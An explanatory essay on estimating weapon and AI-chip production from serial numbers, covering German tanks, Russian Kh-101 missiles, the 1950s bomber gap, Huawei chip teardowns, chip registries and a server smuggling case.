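Panzerworld's *Normandy, 1944*, an enthusiast's compilation, lists 79 Panthers and 98 of the older Mark IV in the 2nd Panzer Division on 10 June. The Panther was by then a normal part of an ordinary panzer division, as the prisoners' reports of July 1943 had suggested. The warning from the wheel study may have reached army intelligence but not the people who chose the tanks, or it may have reached them too late to act on. Better guns might not have helped much, since the 76 mm gun proved unable to penetrate the Panther's sloping front armour.

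Popular accounts go much further and suggest that the serial-number estimates helped win the war. A newspaper column, *How a statistical formula won the war*, describes the Allies as "emboldened" by the low tank estimate when they attacked in 1944, although it ends by joking that statisticians won the war "in their own estimation". The title of History News Network's *How Allied Forces Used Tank Serial Numbers To Defeat The Germans* suggests something similar.

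The tank report can't have been the reason American and British leaders planned to invade in May 1944. They agreed on that target in Washington in May 1943, but the analysts didn't issue their first tyre report until October 1943, and the tank report probably came later still. The tank report might have made commanders more confident in the plan they already had.

Other experts also received credit for D-Day. In September 1944 a *Daily Mail* correspondent wrote that the Allies had acted on a secret report by economists at the Ministry of Economic Warfare (*Depleted Reich*, Papers Past).

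The invasion planners were mainly worried about how many German divisions could reach Normandy, and how soon. An official despatch in The Gazette gives their worst case as 25 to 30 divisions within 20 days of the landing, nine or ten of them armoured. National tank production affected how well Germany could equip those divisions, but planners could not tell from it where the divisions would be. By Panzerworld's count, Germany had 1,544 tanks on the entire Western Front on 10 June. Ruggles and Brodie had good reason to promote their method, but the only contribution to D-Day they claim for it is the warning about Panthers.

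## Has the method worked since 1945, and can a producer defeat it?

The best-documented case since 1945 is a Russian cruise missile, the Kh-101. By late 2022, after months of Western restrictions on electronics exports to Russia, some analysts thought the country could make only about three Kh-101s a month. John Hardie of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, gathered the markings from 16 downed missiles. In Long War Journal's *Estimating Russia's Kh-101 Production Capacity*, he concluded that Russia had made at least seven a month on average since 2018.

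Nobody outside Russia can check this against production records, the way Ruggles and Brodie could for Germany. But the markings and later figures from Ukraine allow some checks.

### Thirteen digits

Every Kh-101 has a 13-digit number. One that fell on 22 October 2022 had the number 3152632207020:

| Digits | Meaning | This missile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 315 | Maker | Raduga Design Bureau |
| 263 | Version | The newer of two known versions |
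| 2 | Quarter | April to June |
| 2 | Last digit of the year | 2022 |
| 07 | Batch | Seventh |
| 020 | Item within the batch | 20th |

Hardie had to infer this format. Investigators who examined missile remains in Kyiv read the digits the same way, according to Ukrinform's *Russia attacking Ukraine with missiles manufactured this autumn*. Dates on components also fit, since a part should be older than the missile it is in. FDD's *Data From Downed Kh-101 ALCMs*, which lists Hardie's evidence, includes a missile whose number gives the last quarter of 2019 and which contained a microchip labelled March 2019. The number on another missile, which crashed in Iran in 2015 on its way to Syria, gives the third quarter of 2013. Its engine dates from the first quarter of that year, if the engine's number follows the same format.

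Conflict Armament Research's *Dating newly produced Russian missiles used in Kyiv attacks* (2022) describes two Kh-101 missiles from an attack on 23 November 2022. Russia had made one between July and September and the other after the start of October. These dates show that export controls had not stopped production, whatever the monthly total was.

### How Hardie reached 402 missiles

Hardie had a full batch number for only ten of the 16 missiles. The calculation goes like this:

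1. The older version had reached batch 24 by the second quarter of 2018, and it later reached at least batch 34. That makes at least one missile from batch 24 and ten full batches after it.
2. Batch numbers started again with the newer version. By 23 November 2022 Russia had made the first missile of batch 11, so it had completed ten more batches and started another.
3. The highest item number in the sample was 20. If every full batch held at least 20 missiles, Russia had made at least 20 × 20 + 2 = 402.
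4. The longest possible period for this production is from 1 April 2018 to 23 November 2022, or 1,698 days. Dividing 402 by 1,698 gives 0.24 missiles a day, or about one every four days.

The chosen dates make the rate as low as possible, but assuming 20 missiles per batch could make it too high. One missile numbered 20 proves only that one batch reached 20. The others could have been smaller, just as German tank firms often left half the serial numbers in a block of 100 unused. If the average batch held only 15 missiles, the total would be 302 and the rate 0.18 a day.

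Russia also didn't always finish one batch before starting the next. The FDD list has missiles from batch 33 in late 2019, batch 34 in the second quarter of 2020, and batch 33 again in the third quarter. So a missile from batch 11 doesn't prove that batch 10 was complete.

The six legible item numbers, each from a different batch, are 1, 10, 13, 15, 16 and 20. If all batches were the same size, the textbook formula would estimate that size as 20 + 20/6 − 1, or about 22. If batches held more than 32 missiles, the chance of all six numbers being 20 or below would be less than 5 per cent, the usual cutoff. Batches of 32 would raise Hardie's rate to 0.38 a day, so 20 looks like a reasonable, slightly cautious assumption.

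### Comparing it with Ukrainian figures

Ukrainian officials gave higher rates at the time. Defence minister Oleksii Reznikov said that Russia had made 120 Kh-101s between 23 February and 18 November 2022, or about 0.44 a day. In December Vadym Skibitsky, deputy head of Ukrainian military intelligence, put the total since the invasion at 240, or 0.82 a day.

Hardie took these figures as a sign that 0.24 was a plausible minimum. But they cover only 2022, and Hardie's data suggest that production had sped up by then. Russia made at least 52 missiles between the tenth missile of batch 8 and the first of batch 11, again assuming 20 to a batch. Even if this took from 1 July to 23 November, the rate was 0.36 a day.

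The serial numbers also limit how high the 2022 total could have been, though Hardie did not calculate that limit. The FDD list includes the 16th missile of batch 6, from the last quarter of 2021, although the photograph is poor. If each batch held 20 missiles, Russia made only 85 more up to and including the first of batch 11. Reznikov's figure of 120 fits the markings much better than Skibitsky's 240. Reznikov's would need batches of 27, which is possible, while Skibitsky's would need batches of about 51, or a great many missiles finished in the last weeks of 2022 and not yet fired.

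Reznikov also said Russia had only 144 Kh-101s when the war began. This fits less well with Hardie's rate, at which Russia would have made over 330 since April 2018. Russia had also used some in Syria. Hardie suspects that 144 was the number Russia was willing to fire at Ukraine, and that it held others back for a possible war with NATO.

### Russia disguises the date

Russia seems to have realised what others could learn from its serial numbers. Defense Express, a Ukrainian military journal, reported that Russia began grinding them off early in 2023. Russia then changed the code, and in August 2023 Kyiv Post described wreckage whose number, read in the usual way, gave an impossible date, the eighth quarter of 2018.

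This disguise lasted about four months. A missile that hit Kyiv on 2 January 2024 had the number 3152639830011, and Kyiv Post reported that Defense Express had decoded it by subtracting 5 from the quarter digit. Subtracting 5 from the year digit as well gives the last quarter of 2023. The same rule turns the impossible date from August into the third quarter of 2023, when that missile fell.

The new code apparently kept the batch and item digits, which matter most for estimating production. If so, the January missile was the 11th of batch 30. At 20 to a batch, Russia had made 391 missiles from the first of batch 11 to this one. It made them in at most 457 days, from the start of October 2022 to the end of December 2023, so it averaged at least 0.86 a day, or 26 a month. That is more than twice the rate for late 2022. The comparison depends on a single new serial number and on batches staying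 the same size, but Ukrainian intelligence also reported rising production. Skibitsky said in August 2023 that Russia planned to make about 40 Kh-101s that month.

Later reports put output higher still. Euromaidan Press's *Russia aims to produce 633 Kh-101 missiles in 2025, investigation finds* (2025) gives 50 missiles a month, based on an investigation by the Ukrainian broadcaster Channel 24. A few weeks later OSW (2025), a Warsaw research institute, cited Ukrainian military intelligence for a figure of up to 60.

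The figures for 2026 disagree. *Russia produces up to 50 Kh-101 cruise missiles per month* (Konyk, 2026) reports a Ukrainian colonel's June estimate of 40 to 50 a month. NV's *Ukrainian intelligence data reveals drop in monthly Russian missile manufacturing* (2026) reports a fall from 70 in April to 60 in July, but Skibitsky then said that Russia had made 87 in July. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's military intelligence reveals Russian missile production figures 'exceeding monthly targets'* calls this 140 per cent of the planned output but gives the target as 72, and 87 is only 121 per cent of 72.

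This evidence doesn't test Hardie's estimate directly, because all but one figure concerns later years. The exception is for 2021, when Russia made 56 Kh-101s, according to the Channel 24 investigation. That is 0.15 a day, which is below Hardie's average but compatible with it if Russia averaged 0.26 a day over the rest of the period. The later figures support Hardie's broader conclusion that Russian missile production was surviving the sanctions.

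### New missiles and old stocks

Investigators have used markings on Russian weapons more often to measure the time between manufacture and use than to estimate total production. Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation that traces weapons, documented seven more Kh-101s in November 2023. Russia had fired three within two months of making them and another three within three months. Breaking Defense (2023) reports a similar case from CAR, a Kh-59MK2 missile that Russia made in the last quarter of 2022 and fired in March 2023.

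CAR thinks these short times are a sign of strained stocks. That is plausible, but an army can fire new missiles while keeping a large reserve, and analysts never see the markings on stored missiles because they leave no wreckage. Russia has also fired older missiles alongside new ones. The FDD list has two missiles downed on 22 October 2022, one from 2019 and one from 2022.

Work on drones has followed the same pattern. Conflict Armament Research examined the remains of two Geran-2 drones in July 2023 and identified them as a Russian-made variant of Iran's Shahed. The commonly cited production figure for such drones, up to 170 a day across two types in mid-2025, comes from Ukrainian intelligence, not from a published analysis of serial numbers. In Euromaidan Press' *Production dates on downed Russian weapons* (2026), the Ukrainian defence adviser Serhii Beskrestnov says that a drone which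 hit Kharkiv on 4 June 2026 was only days old. Most other Russian weapons were also being used soon after they were made. The exception was the Iskander ballistic missile. Those fired in mid-2026 had 2025 dates, which suggests that Russia had a stockpile. So the disguise of 2023 has not stopped outsiders from dating Russian weapons.

### Korea and the bomber gap

During the Cold War, Western analysts had few Soviet weapons to examine, though the Korean War supplied some. Sinkov says in *Soviet Science and Technology* (written in 1954–55 and later published inside the US National Security Agency) that studies of captured equipment sometimes revealed how many items the Soviets had made and where. Serial numbers are the obvious source for such totals, though Sinkov doesn't say so. The samples were small, and the equipment could be several years old.

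Photographs mattered more for estimating Soviet bomber production. CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* describes a 1955 air display at which apparently the same ten Bison heavy bombers flew past repeatedly in different formations. Western observers thought they had seen at least 20, and inferred that the Soviet Union might have up to 40. American estimates of Soviet bomber production rose sharply, and people began to talk of a "bomber gap".

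The CIA was already cutting its figures the next year. Its *Quarterly Estimate of the Production of Aircraft in the Sino-Soviet Bloc* (1956) put Bison production at 56 by the end of June, but added that late evidence pointed to about 35 at most. It cited the small number of Bisons that observers had seen at the Moscow plant. According to *Metz, France*, a museum's web page, American U-2 spy planes photographed nine bomber bases that July, and the photographs showed no Bisons. The page says that from November the CIA based new production figures on these photographs.

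In May 1957, the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* put the number of Bisons in service at 35 to 45, about half what analysts had projected for mid-year. It also questioned the existing forecast of about 800 heavy bombers in service by mid-1960. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster* compares the next two official estimates of heavy bombers and tankers for 1960, which fell from 400–600 when made in 1957 to only 100–200 when made in 1958.

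The lower estimate of Bison strength therefore seems to have come mostly from photographs and sightings. Numbers on the aircraft may also have contributed, but this is hard to confirm because the CIA has withheld almost all of its *Downward Revision of Estimates on Soviet BISON Strength* (1957).

The method has had civilian uses too. *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* lists studies of court cases and leaked diplomatic cables, and hobbyists have used serial numbers to estimate sales of the Commodore 64, a home computer of the 1980s.

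### What a producer can do to its numbers

A producer can make serial-number analysis much harder, but the people who repair and inspect its goods use the numbers. Every defence either gives them less information or requires the producer to keep better records.

**Leaving the numbers off** hides the most. A captured missile without a number proves only that the producer made one missile. But if some fuses turn out to be faulty, the army can't tell which missiles contain them and has to test or scrap the whole stock. The factory also can't trace a failure back to the week or the machine that caused it. This defence suits missiles better than tanks, because a producer could remove a missile's number just before launch, when it will never need another spare part, while a tank needs its number for as long as it needs repairs.

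The producer would also have to remove the markings from components, including those from foreign suppliers. Gary Somerville, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute in London, says in RUSI's *Russia Caught Trying to Conceal Key Detail About Its Cruise Missiles* that Russia has not removed markings consistently across its weapons. Design changes also make it easy to tell Kh-101s built after the 2022 invasion from older ones, even without the serial number.

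**Skipping ranges** is cheaper. One large jump does little good, because an analyst with a decent sample will see it. Small gaps are no safer if they follow a pattern, as they did in German chassis numbers. Random gaps would be much harder to detect. If a factory stamps only one number in three, chosen at random, an outsider's estimate will be about three times too high, and the captured numbers will still look like a good random sample.

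Skipping numbers causes the factory little trouble. Each item still has its own number and later items still have higher numbers, so recalls and parts catalogues work as before. But an outsider can see changes in output. If the numbers advance twice as far in February as in January, production has probably doubled. Suppliers would also have to skip numbers in the same proportion, or an analyst could work out the true total from the gearbox numbers.

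**Separate series** for different plants or versions make each sample smaller. If a factory has made 1,000 tanks in one series and the Allies capture 20, the standard deviation of Goodman's estimator is about 47 tanks. If the factory splits the same production into four equal series and the Allies capture five tanks from each, the standard deviation for the total rises to about 84. The larger danger for the analyst is missing a series altogether, as happened with the V-2 test rockets. The main burden on the producer is the extra paperwork of recording which series each item belongs to.

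**Coded numbers** hide production only if the code is hard to break. Russia's rule was easy to break because analysts already knew the old format, and knew that a missile can't have been made after the day it fell. A modern cipher would be far stronger. The factory could number its tanks in order, encrypt each number with a secret key and stamp the result on the tank. It could still recover the order, but the labels would look random to anyone without the key. A repair depot would need the key, or contact with someone who had it, to find out which version of the tank it was repairing. An enemy that obtained the key could read every label it had already collected.

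A producer can push an estimate up or down with false serial numbers. *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* suggests borrowing "chaffing" from cryptography, where a sender mixes false messages with real ones that only the intended reader can pick out. The textbook formula is very vulnerable to false numbers because it uses only the highest serial number. For four tanks numbered 19, 40, 42 and 60, the estimate is 74. If the last tank were falsely numbered 600, the estimate would be 749. A producer that wanted to look weaker could stamp the same number on several tanks.

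An analyst would be suspicious of a jump from 42 to 600, so the producer would need many false numbers spread over the whole range. These would also disrupt its own maintenance. A workshop that orders parts by chassis number would get the wrong ones, and a recall by number would miss some of the faulty tanks, unless every depot could consult a second, accurate register. A register that many people can consult is much harder to keep secret.

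### Random labels and repeat sightings

The last defence is to give each item a random label from a very large range. The factory keeps a database that links each label to a date, version and production line, so it can still organise recalls and trace faults. The factory and any depot that needs to identify an item depend heavily on this database. Keeping such a database would have been laborious in 1943 but is routine now.

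Random labels remove the order that the German tank problem depends on, but an outsider can still tell when the same item turns up twice. Ecologists use such repeats to estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and then count how many animals in the next catch are marked.

Suppose an observer records the labels on 100 trucks and later records another 100, of which five were also in the first group. Since 5 per cent of the second group had been seen before, the first 100 trucks were probably about 5 per cent of the total, which suggests 2,000 trucks. In general,

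estimate = first group × second group / repeats = 100 × 100 / 5 = 2,000.

This estimate is rough because it depends on only five repeats. Three repeats would have given about 3,300 trucks, and eight would have given 1,250. A 95 per cent range runs from around 900 to around 6,000. If the same 2,000 trucks had serial numbers in order, a sample of 200 would give an estimate with a standard deviation of about nine trucks, compared with around 900 for random labels. A producer that switches to random labels therefore makes outsiders' error about a hundred times as large.

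The method also assumes that every truck is equally likely to appear in each group. If some trucks use the observed road every day and others never do, the observer will see too many repeats and the estimate will be too low. If the factory adds trucks between the two counts, the first group becomes a smaller share of the total, and the estimate is closer to the total at the time of the second count than at the first.

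The method would have worked well at the 1955 air display. An observer who could read a unique number on each Bison would have recorded ten aircraft and then the same ten again, giving an estimate of 10 × 10 / 10 = 10 aircraft.

Estimating production from repeat sightings rarely works for weapons that analysts recover as wreckage, because a missile that has exploded cannot be recovered again. Investigators in Kyiv could collect 100 Russian missiles and then another 100 without finding a repeat, whether Russia had made 200 or 200,000. They might find two labels from one missile that broke apart, but that would not help them estimate how many others there were.

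Documents are an exception because they can record the same tank more than once. In the papers that the wartime analysts used, a tank could appear in a repair ledger in March and on a division's list in May. With enough of these records, the analysts could have estimated German tank numbers from how often the same chassis numbers recurred, even if those numbers had been random. The estimate would probably have been too low, since tanks that kept breaking down would have appeared in the ledgers more often than the rest.

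## What can the markings on AI chips and servers show?

Hardware is the part of the AI industry that most resembles the German tank, because factories make AI chips in large numbers and give each one a serial number. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia, an American firm, sells more of them than any other company. A typical server holds eight GPUs, and a large data centre has thousands of servers.

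Governments want to count these chips for much the same reason the Allies wanted to count tanks. The United States restricts exports of the best ones to China, so American officials want to know how many have reached China anyway, and how many of its own the Chinese company Huawei can make.

### What is on the label

A data-centre chip has a few lines of print on top of its package. These usually include a part number, a date code for the year and week of packaging, and a lot code that identifies the batch. Once the chip is in a server, a heat sink covers the print. The circuit board under the chip has its own serial number, and so does the server, usually on a sticker on the case.

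Software can read some identifiers too. According to Nvidia's documentation, its monitoring program, nvidia-smi, can show a GPU's serial number, which matches the one printed on the board, and its UUID, a long string that is unique to the GPU and matches no printed label. Nvidia's data-centre chips since the H100, which came out in 2022, also have a secret cryptographic key from the factory. The chip can sign a message with this key, and anyone can check the signature against a certificate from Nvidia.

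The documentation describes serial numbers as unique but does not state that they run in order. They may be partly sequential, since a manufacturer needs to know when it made a faulty board. An outsider would have to work out the numbering system from a large sample, as the London analysts did with tyres, and large samples are hard to get. The people who see printed labels are mostly assemblers, owners, repairers and inspectors. A customer who rents a GPU over the internet can often read its identifiers, unless the cloud company hides them.

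UUIDs have no useful order, but a customer could still look for repeats. Suppose someone rents 1,000 GPUs from a cloud company and later rents another 1,000, of which 20 were in the first group. That suggests the company has about 50,000 GPUs for such orders, but it doesn't show how many Nvidia has produced. The estimate would be far too low if the company tended to give returning customers the same machines.

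Chip counts also depend on what counts as one chip. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU, from the generation after the H100, has two pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of 6 million Blackwell GPUs sold by October 2025, but Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates chip sales, notes that he was counting dies, which makes 3 million packages.

### Taking chips apart

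Around the end of 2023 Huawei released a laptop, the Qingyun L540, with a surprisingly advanced processor. Some experts thought that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, had got around American sanctions and could now make 5-nanometre chips. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, opened one of the laptops. Its report, *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop*, identifies the processor's manufacturer as TSMC, in Taiwan, and dates the packaging to week 35 of 2020, in late August. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders that year because of tighter American rules.

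TechInsights had better evidence than the date code, which is easy to fake. It compared the chip's internal wiring and manufacturing process, which a new label can't change, with those of the Kirin 9000, an earlier Huawei processor, and found that they matched. British engineers had similarly examined the rubber from German tanks.

More than three years had passed between packaging and sale, which suggests that Huawei had a stockpile. One laptop could not show how big the stockpile was, and AJOT's *Huawei teardown shows 5nm chip made in Taiwan not China* says it was unclear how Huawei had obtained the chip. The teardown removed the evidence that SMIC could make 5-nanometre chips, but didn't prove that SMIC was unable to make them.

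Teardowns of Huawei's Ascend chips, designed for AI data centres, had larger consequences. In 2024 TechInsights found a TSMC die in an Ascend 910B, although US rules barred Huawei from buying this technology. According to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, TSMC informed the American and Taiwanese governments and suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had reportedly ordered matching chips. The chip exposed a possible supply route, much as an inspector's stamp had led to Polte.

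It could not show how many dies had taken that route. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* takes its figure from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Government officials told the centre that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies, enough for a million of Huawei's next chip, the 910C, which uses two dies.

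TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had examined the 910C. In October, Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that multiple samples contained TSMC dies, along with parts from the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. At least some of China's best AI chips therefore depended on foreign components.

The share of 910Cs with TSMC dies is much harder to establish. If TechInsights had opened five randomly chosen chips and found TSMC dies in all of them, up to 45 per cent of all 910Cs could still have had Chinese dies, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. But a laboratory has to take whatever chips it can get, so its sample is unlikely to be random.

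Supposedly identical products can also contain different parts. Tom's Hardware's *SemiAnalysis opens its own chip teardown lab* describes a teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro phone processor. The laboratory found Samsung memory with the processor, but some 16-gigabyte versions had memory from the Chinese company CXMT.

Phone chips are a poor guide to what China can make for data centres. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) confirms that SMIC made the Kirin 9030 phone chip with its new N+3 process, but predicts that too few large AI chips made with it would work for the process to be viable. In its study of Huawei's prospects, Epoch AI thinks Huawei is using N+3 for its current AI chip, the Ascend 950, and will make about 1.07 million of them in 2026.

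Die size may explain part of the difference. The share of dies that work falls exponentially as their area grows. In an example from Epoch, 70 per cent of phone dies with an area of 137 square millimetres work, which implies only 12 per cent for dies of 800 square millimetres. The Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and the same formula implies that about 35 per cent of these work (0.7^(400/137)), which is wasteful but perhaps tolerable. A teardown of the 950 could confirm which process SMIC used, but not how many faulty dies it threw away.

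### Counting chips without serial numbers

The main published estimates of chip numbers don't use serial numbers. Epoch starts with Nvidia's reported revenue, estimates how much came from each type of chip, and divides each amount by an estimated price for that chip. Huang's public statements provide a check, much as the Speer Ministry figures did for tanks.

| Chips sold by October 2025 | Epoch's estimate | Nvidia's figure | Error |
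| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |

The total looks more accurate than its parts because their errors cancel out, as they did in the tank comparison. Epoch had also adjusted some of its prices in light of Huang's figures, so the check is not fully independent. Still, the errors are small enough that outsiders have little need for serial numbers when a company reports its revenue in this much detail.

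Estimates of Huawei's output are less certain. Epoch puts production at 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and expects 1.5 million in 2026. It bases the 2026 estimate on a component, as the study of Panther wheels did. AI chips need fast memory, which is scarce in China, so Epoch estimates how much Huawei can get and how many chips that memory could equip.

The calculation for Huawei's old stock of memory goes like this:

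1. China had stockpiled about 13 million stacks of memory before American export controls took effect. Epoch assumes that 80 per cent, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei.
2. By the end of 2025 Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight each. They contain about 6.1 million stacks. Epoch assumes that a fifth of chips fail during packaging, so Huawei must have used 7.6 million.
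3. That leaves 2.8 million stacks, enough to attempt 350,000 more 910Cs and finish 280,000.

The result depends heavily on the first assumption. If Huawei got 70 per cent of the stockpile, it could finish only 150,000 more chips, compared with 410,000 if it got 90 per cent.

Epoch notes that its total for 2026 matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. But half of Epoch's total, 750,000 chips of the 950PR version, comes from another press report about Huawei's plans, so the match may partly reflect two reports of the same plan. As with the V-1, a supply of components also doesn't guarantee finished products.

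Smuggling is even harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The evidence comes from indictments and investigative journalism. Known allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered, but Epoch considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible.

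Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but it doesn't show which chips were in the servers.

Serial numbers could greatly narrow the estimate of Huawei's chip production if the company assigned them in order. With 20 numbers from one unbroken series, the 95 per cent upper bound on the total would be about 16 per cent above the highest number observed. But nobody seems to have published how Huawei numbers its Ascend chips.

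Serial numbers would be less useful for counting smuggled chips. An H100 in Shenzhen has a number from the same series as an H100 in Texas, so a sample from Shenzhen would at best give an estimate of Nvidia's total production. To learn how many chips had been smuggled, an analyst would need to know where each chip was supposed to be.

One such comparison involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to reporting quoted by Epoch, the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 does not prove that any GPUs went to China, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none did.

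### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would make this kind of comparison routine. It would list every chip's identifier, owner and location, and owners would have to report sales and moves. Unlike analysts in the German tank problem, an inspector with a registry would already know the total and would use the identifiers to check whether particular chips are where they should be. The identifiers wouldn't need to be sequential, so a manufacturer could randomize them to keep its output secret from anyone without access to the registry.

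A location check could test a registry entry without a visit. A computer at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the computer measures the delay. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. An owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer. The check fails if someone copies the key to another device.

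The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to have a way to verify where advanced chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, statements from companies, and location signals. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

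The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had passed a version in March, and Congress was negotiating whether to include it in the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee supported adding a group of chip bills to the defence bill.

Even if the bill passes, it may not lead to location signals. The Commerce Department would choose the method, and under the March version it would have up to a year to impose a requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is a good one, because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming has time to prepare.

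### Three hundred checks

Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a small random sample. Suppose 1 per cent of the chips in a registry are missing, and an inspector picks 300 entries at random and asks to see those chips. The chance that all 300 are present is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so the inspector has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

The number of checks needed to detect a given percentage of missing chips hardly depends on the size of the registry, but the number of chips that could escape notice grows with it. One per cent of 10,000 chips is only 100, while 1 per cent of a million is 10,000, enough for a serious AI project. An inspector needs about 3,000 checks to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing that 1,000 chips are missing from a million.

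The checks also need to be independent. Chips usually disappear a whole server at a time. An inspector who opened 38 servers with eight chips each would see 304 chips, but if whole servers were missing, these would count as only 38 independent checks. The chance of finding a gap would then be 32 per cent rather than 95. The analysts who studied the Panther's wheels had the same problem with 48 tyres from one tank.

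Finding a chip in the right place does not show what its owner has used it for. In a 2023 paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check this. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training, and developers would keep a full account of each large training run. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and check that the saved records matched the declared runs. If 1 per cent of chips held evidence of undeclared training, 300 checks would again give a 95 per cent chance of finding some. This would work only if chips saved the records reliably and owners could not erase them.

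### Moving the stickers

All of these calculations assume that an inspector can tell a real chip from a fake, which an American criminal case calls into question. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to send restricted Nvidia chips to China. The indictment alleges that a front company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and that many of them went on to China in unmarked boxes.

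To hide this, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the conspirators set up thousands of dummy servers, which looked like the real ones but did not work. They showed some to the manufacturer's auditors in August 2025. Before a later inspection by the Commerce Department, surveillance cameras allegedly recorded two of them using a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes.

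One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that the four counts included conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, adds that Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that the third defendant has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant.

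A larger sample would not have helped an inspector who only read the stickers. If the allegations are right, the real servers had already gone, and even 300 checks would have found only correct labels. Opening one machine and trying to switch it on would have revealed more. Unlike a German factory worker, a smuggler who expects an inspection has a reason to change the labels.

An inspector can't rely on a serial number shown on a screen, because the owner could have altered the software to display any number. Asking the chip itself to sign a message is much safer, since a dummy has no key. A smuggler might still connect the dummy to the real chip in China and have that chip sign the message. If the real chip were 2,000 kilometres away, the round trip by fibre would take at least 20 milliseconds, while a chip in the same room could reply much faster. The inspector would therefore need to time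 the reply or disconnect the machine from any network.

Copying labels is also risky for the smuggler. If the real server keeps its number and someone later sends it for repair, the same number will appear in two places. A registry that recorded repairs could flag the duplicate.

### What a chip count leaves out

Even a perfect count of chips is only a rough measure of computing power. Epoch expects Huawei to make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, but expects those chips to provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power, because Nvidia's are much faster.

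A chip count is more useful when converted into H100-equivalents, but the right conversion depends on what the chips are used for. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s, which were designed to comply with export rules, and converts them to about 224,000 H100s. That conversion is mainly useful for training. ChinaTalk argues that the H20 may be better than an H100 at running a finished model for users, because its memory is unusually fast.

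A chip's output also depends on the software it runs. Epoch cites measurements in which the same Nvidia hardware produced 1,920 tokens (pieces of text) per second per GPU with one program and 9,228 with another. An outsider who counted the chips correctly could therefore misjudge their output almost fivefold.

A chip count gives a rough upper limit on how much AI work an owner can do. It does not show whether the chips are being used to train a new model, run experiments or answer customers' questions, or are still in boxes because they have no power connection yet.

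## What can version names and other labels on AI models show?

AI models carry labels too, and outsiders can see many of them. A model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training. The developer copies this file to the servers that answer customers' requests. Customers' programs usually send these requests through an API, which lets one program use another over the internet.

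Labels on AI models rarely meet all four conditions for estimating a total: the numbers run in order, any gaps are known, sightings are unbiased, and each unit has one label. Most of the labels are counts of something other than models.

| Label | Who sees it | In order? | One label stands for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version number | Everyone | Mostly, with gaps | A public release |
| Build number | Anyone with the software | Usually | A release of an app or tool |
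| Backend fingerprint | API customers | Not stated | A server configuration |
| Request identifier | The customer who sent the request | Not stated | A request |
| Credit line | Readers of public code | No number | A saved change to the code |
| Code name | Testers and readers of leaked code | Rarely | A model entered for testing |

### Version numbers and dates

Anthropic used to put a date in the name of each Claude model, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. Since the 4.6 generation it has left the date out, as in claude-sonnet-4-6. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each dateless name still refers to one fixed set of weights, and any update gets a new name.

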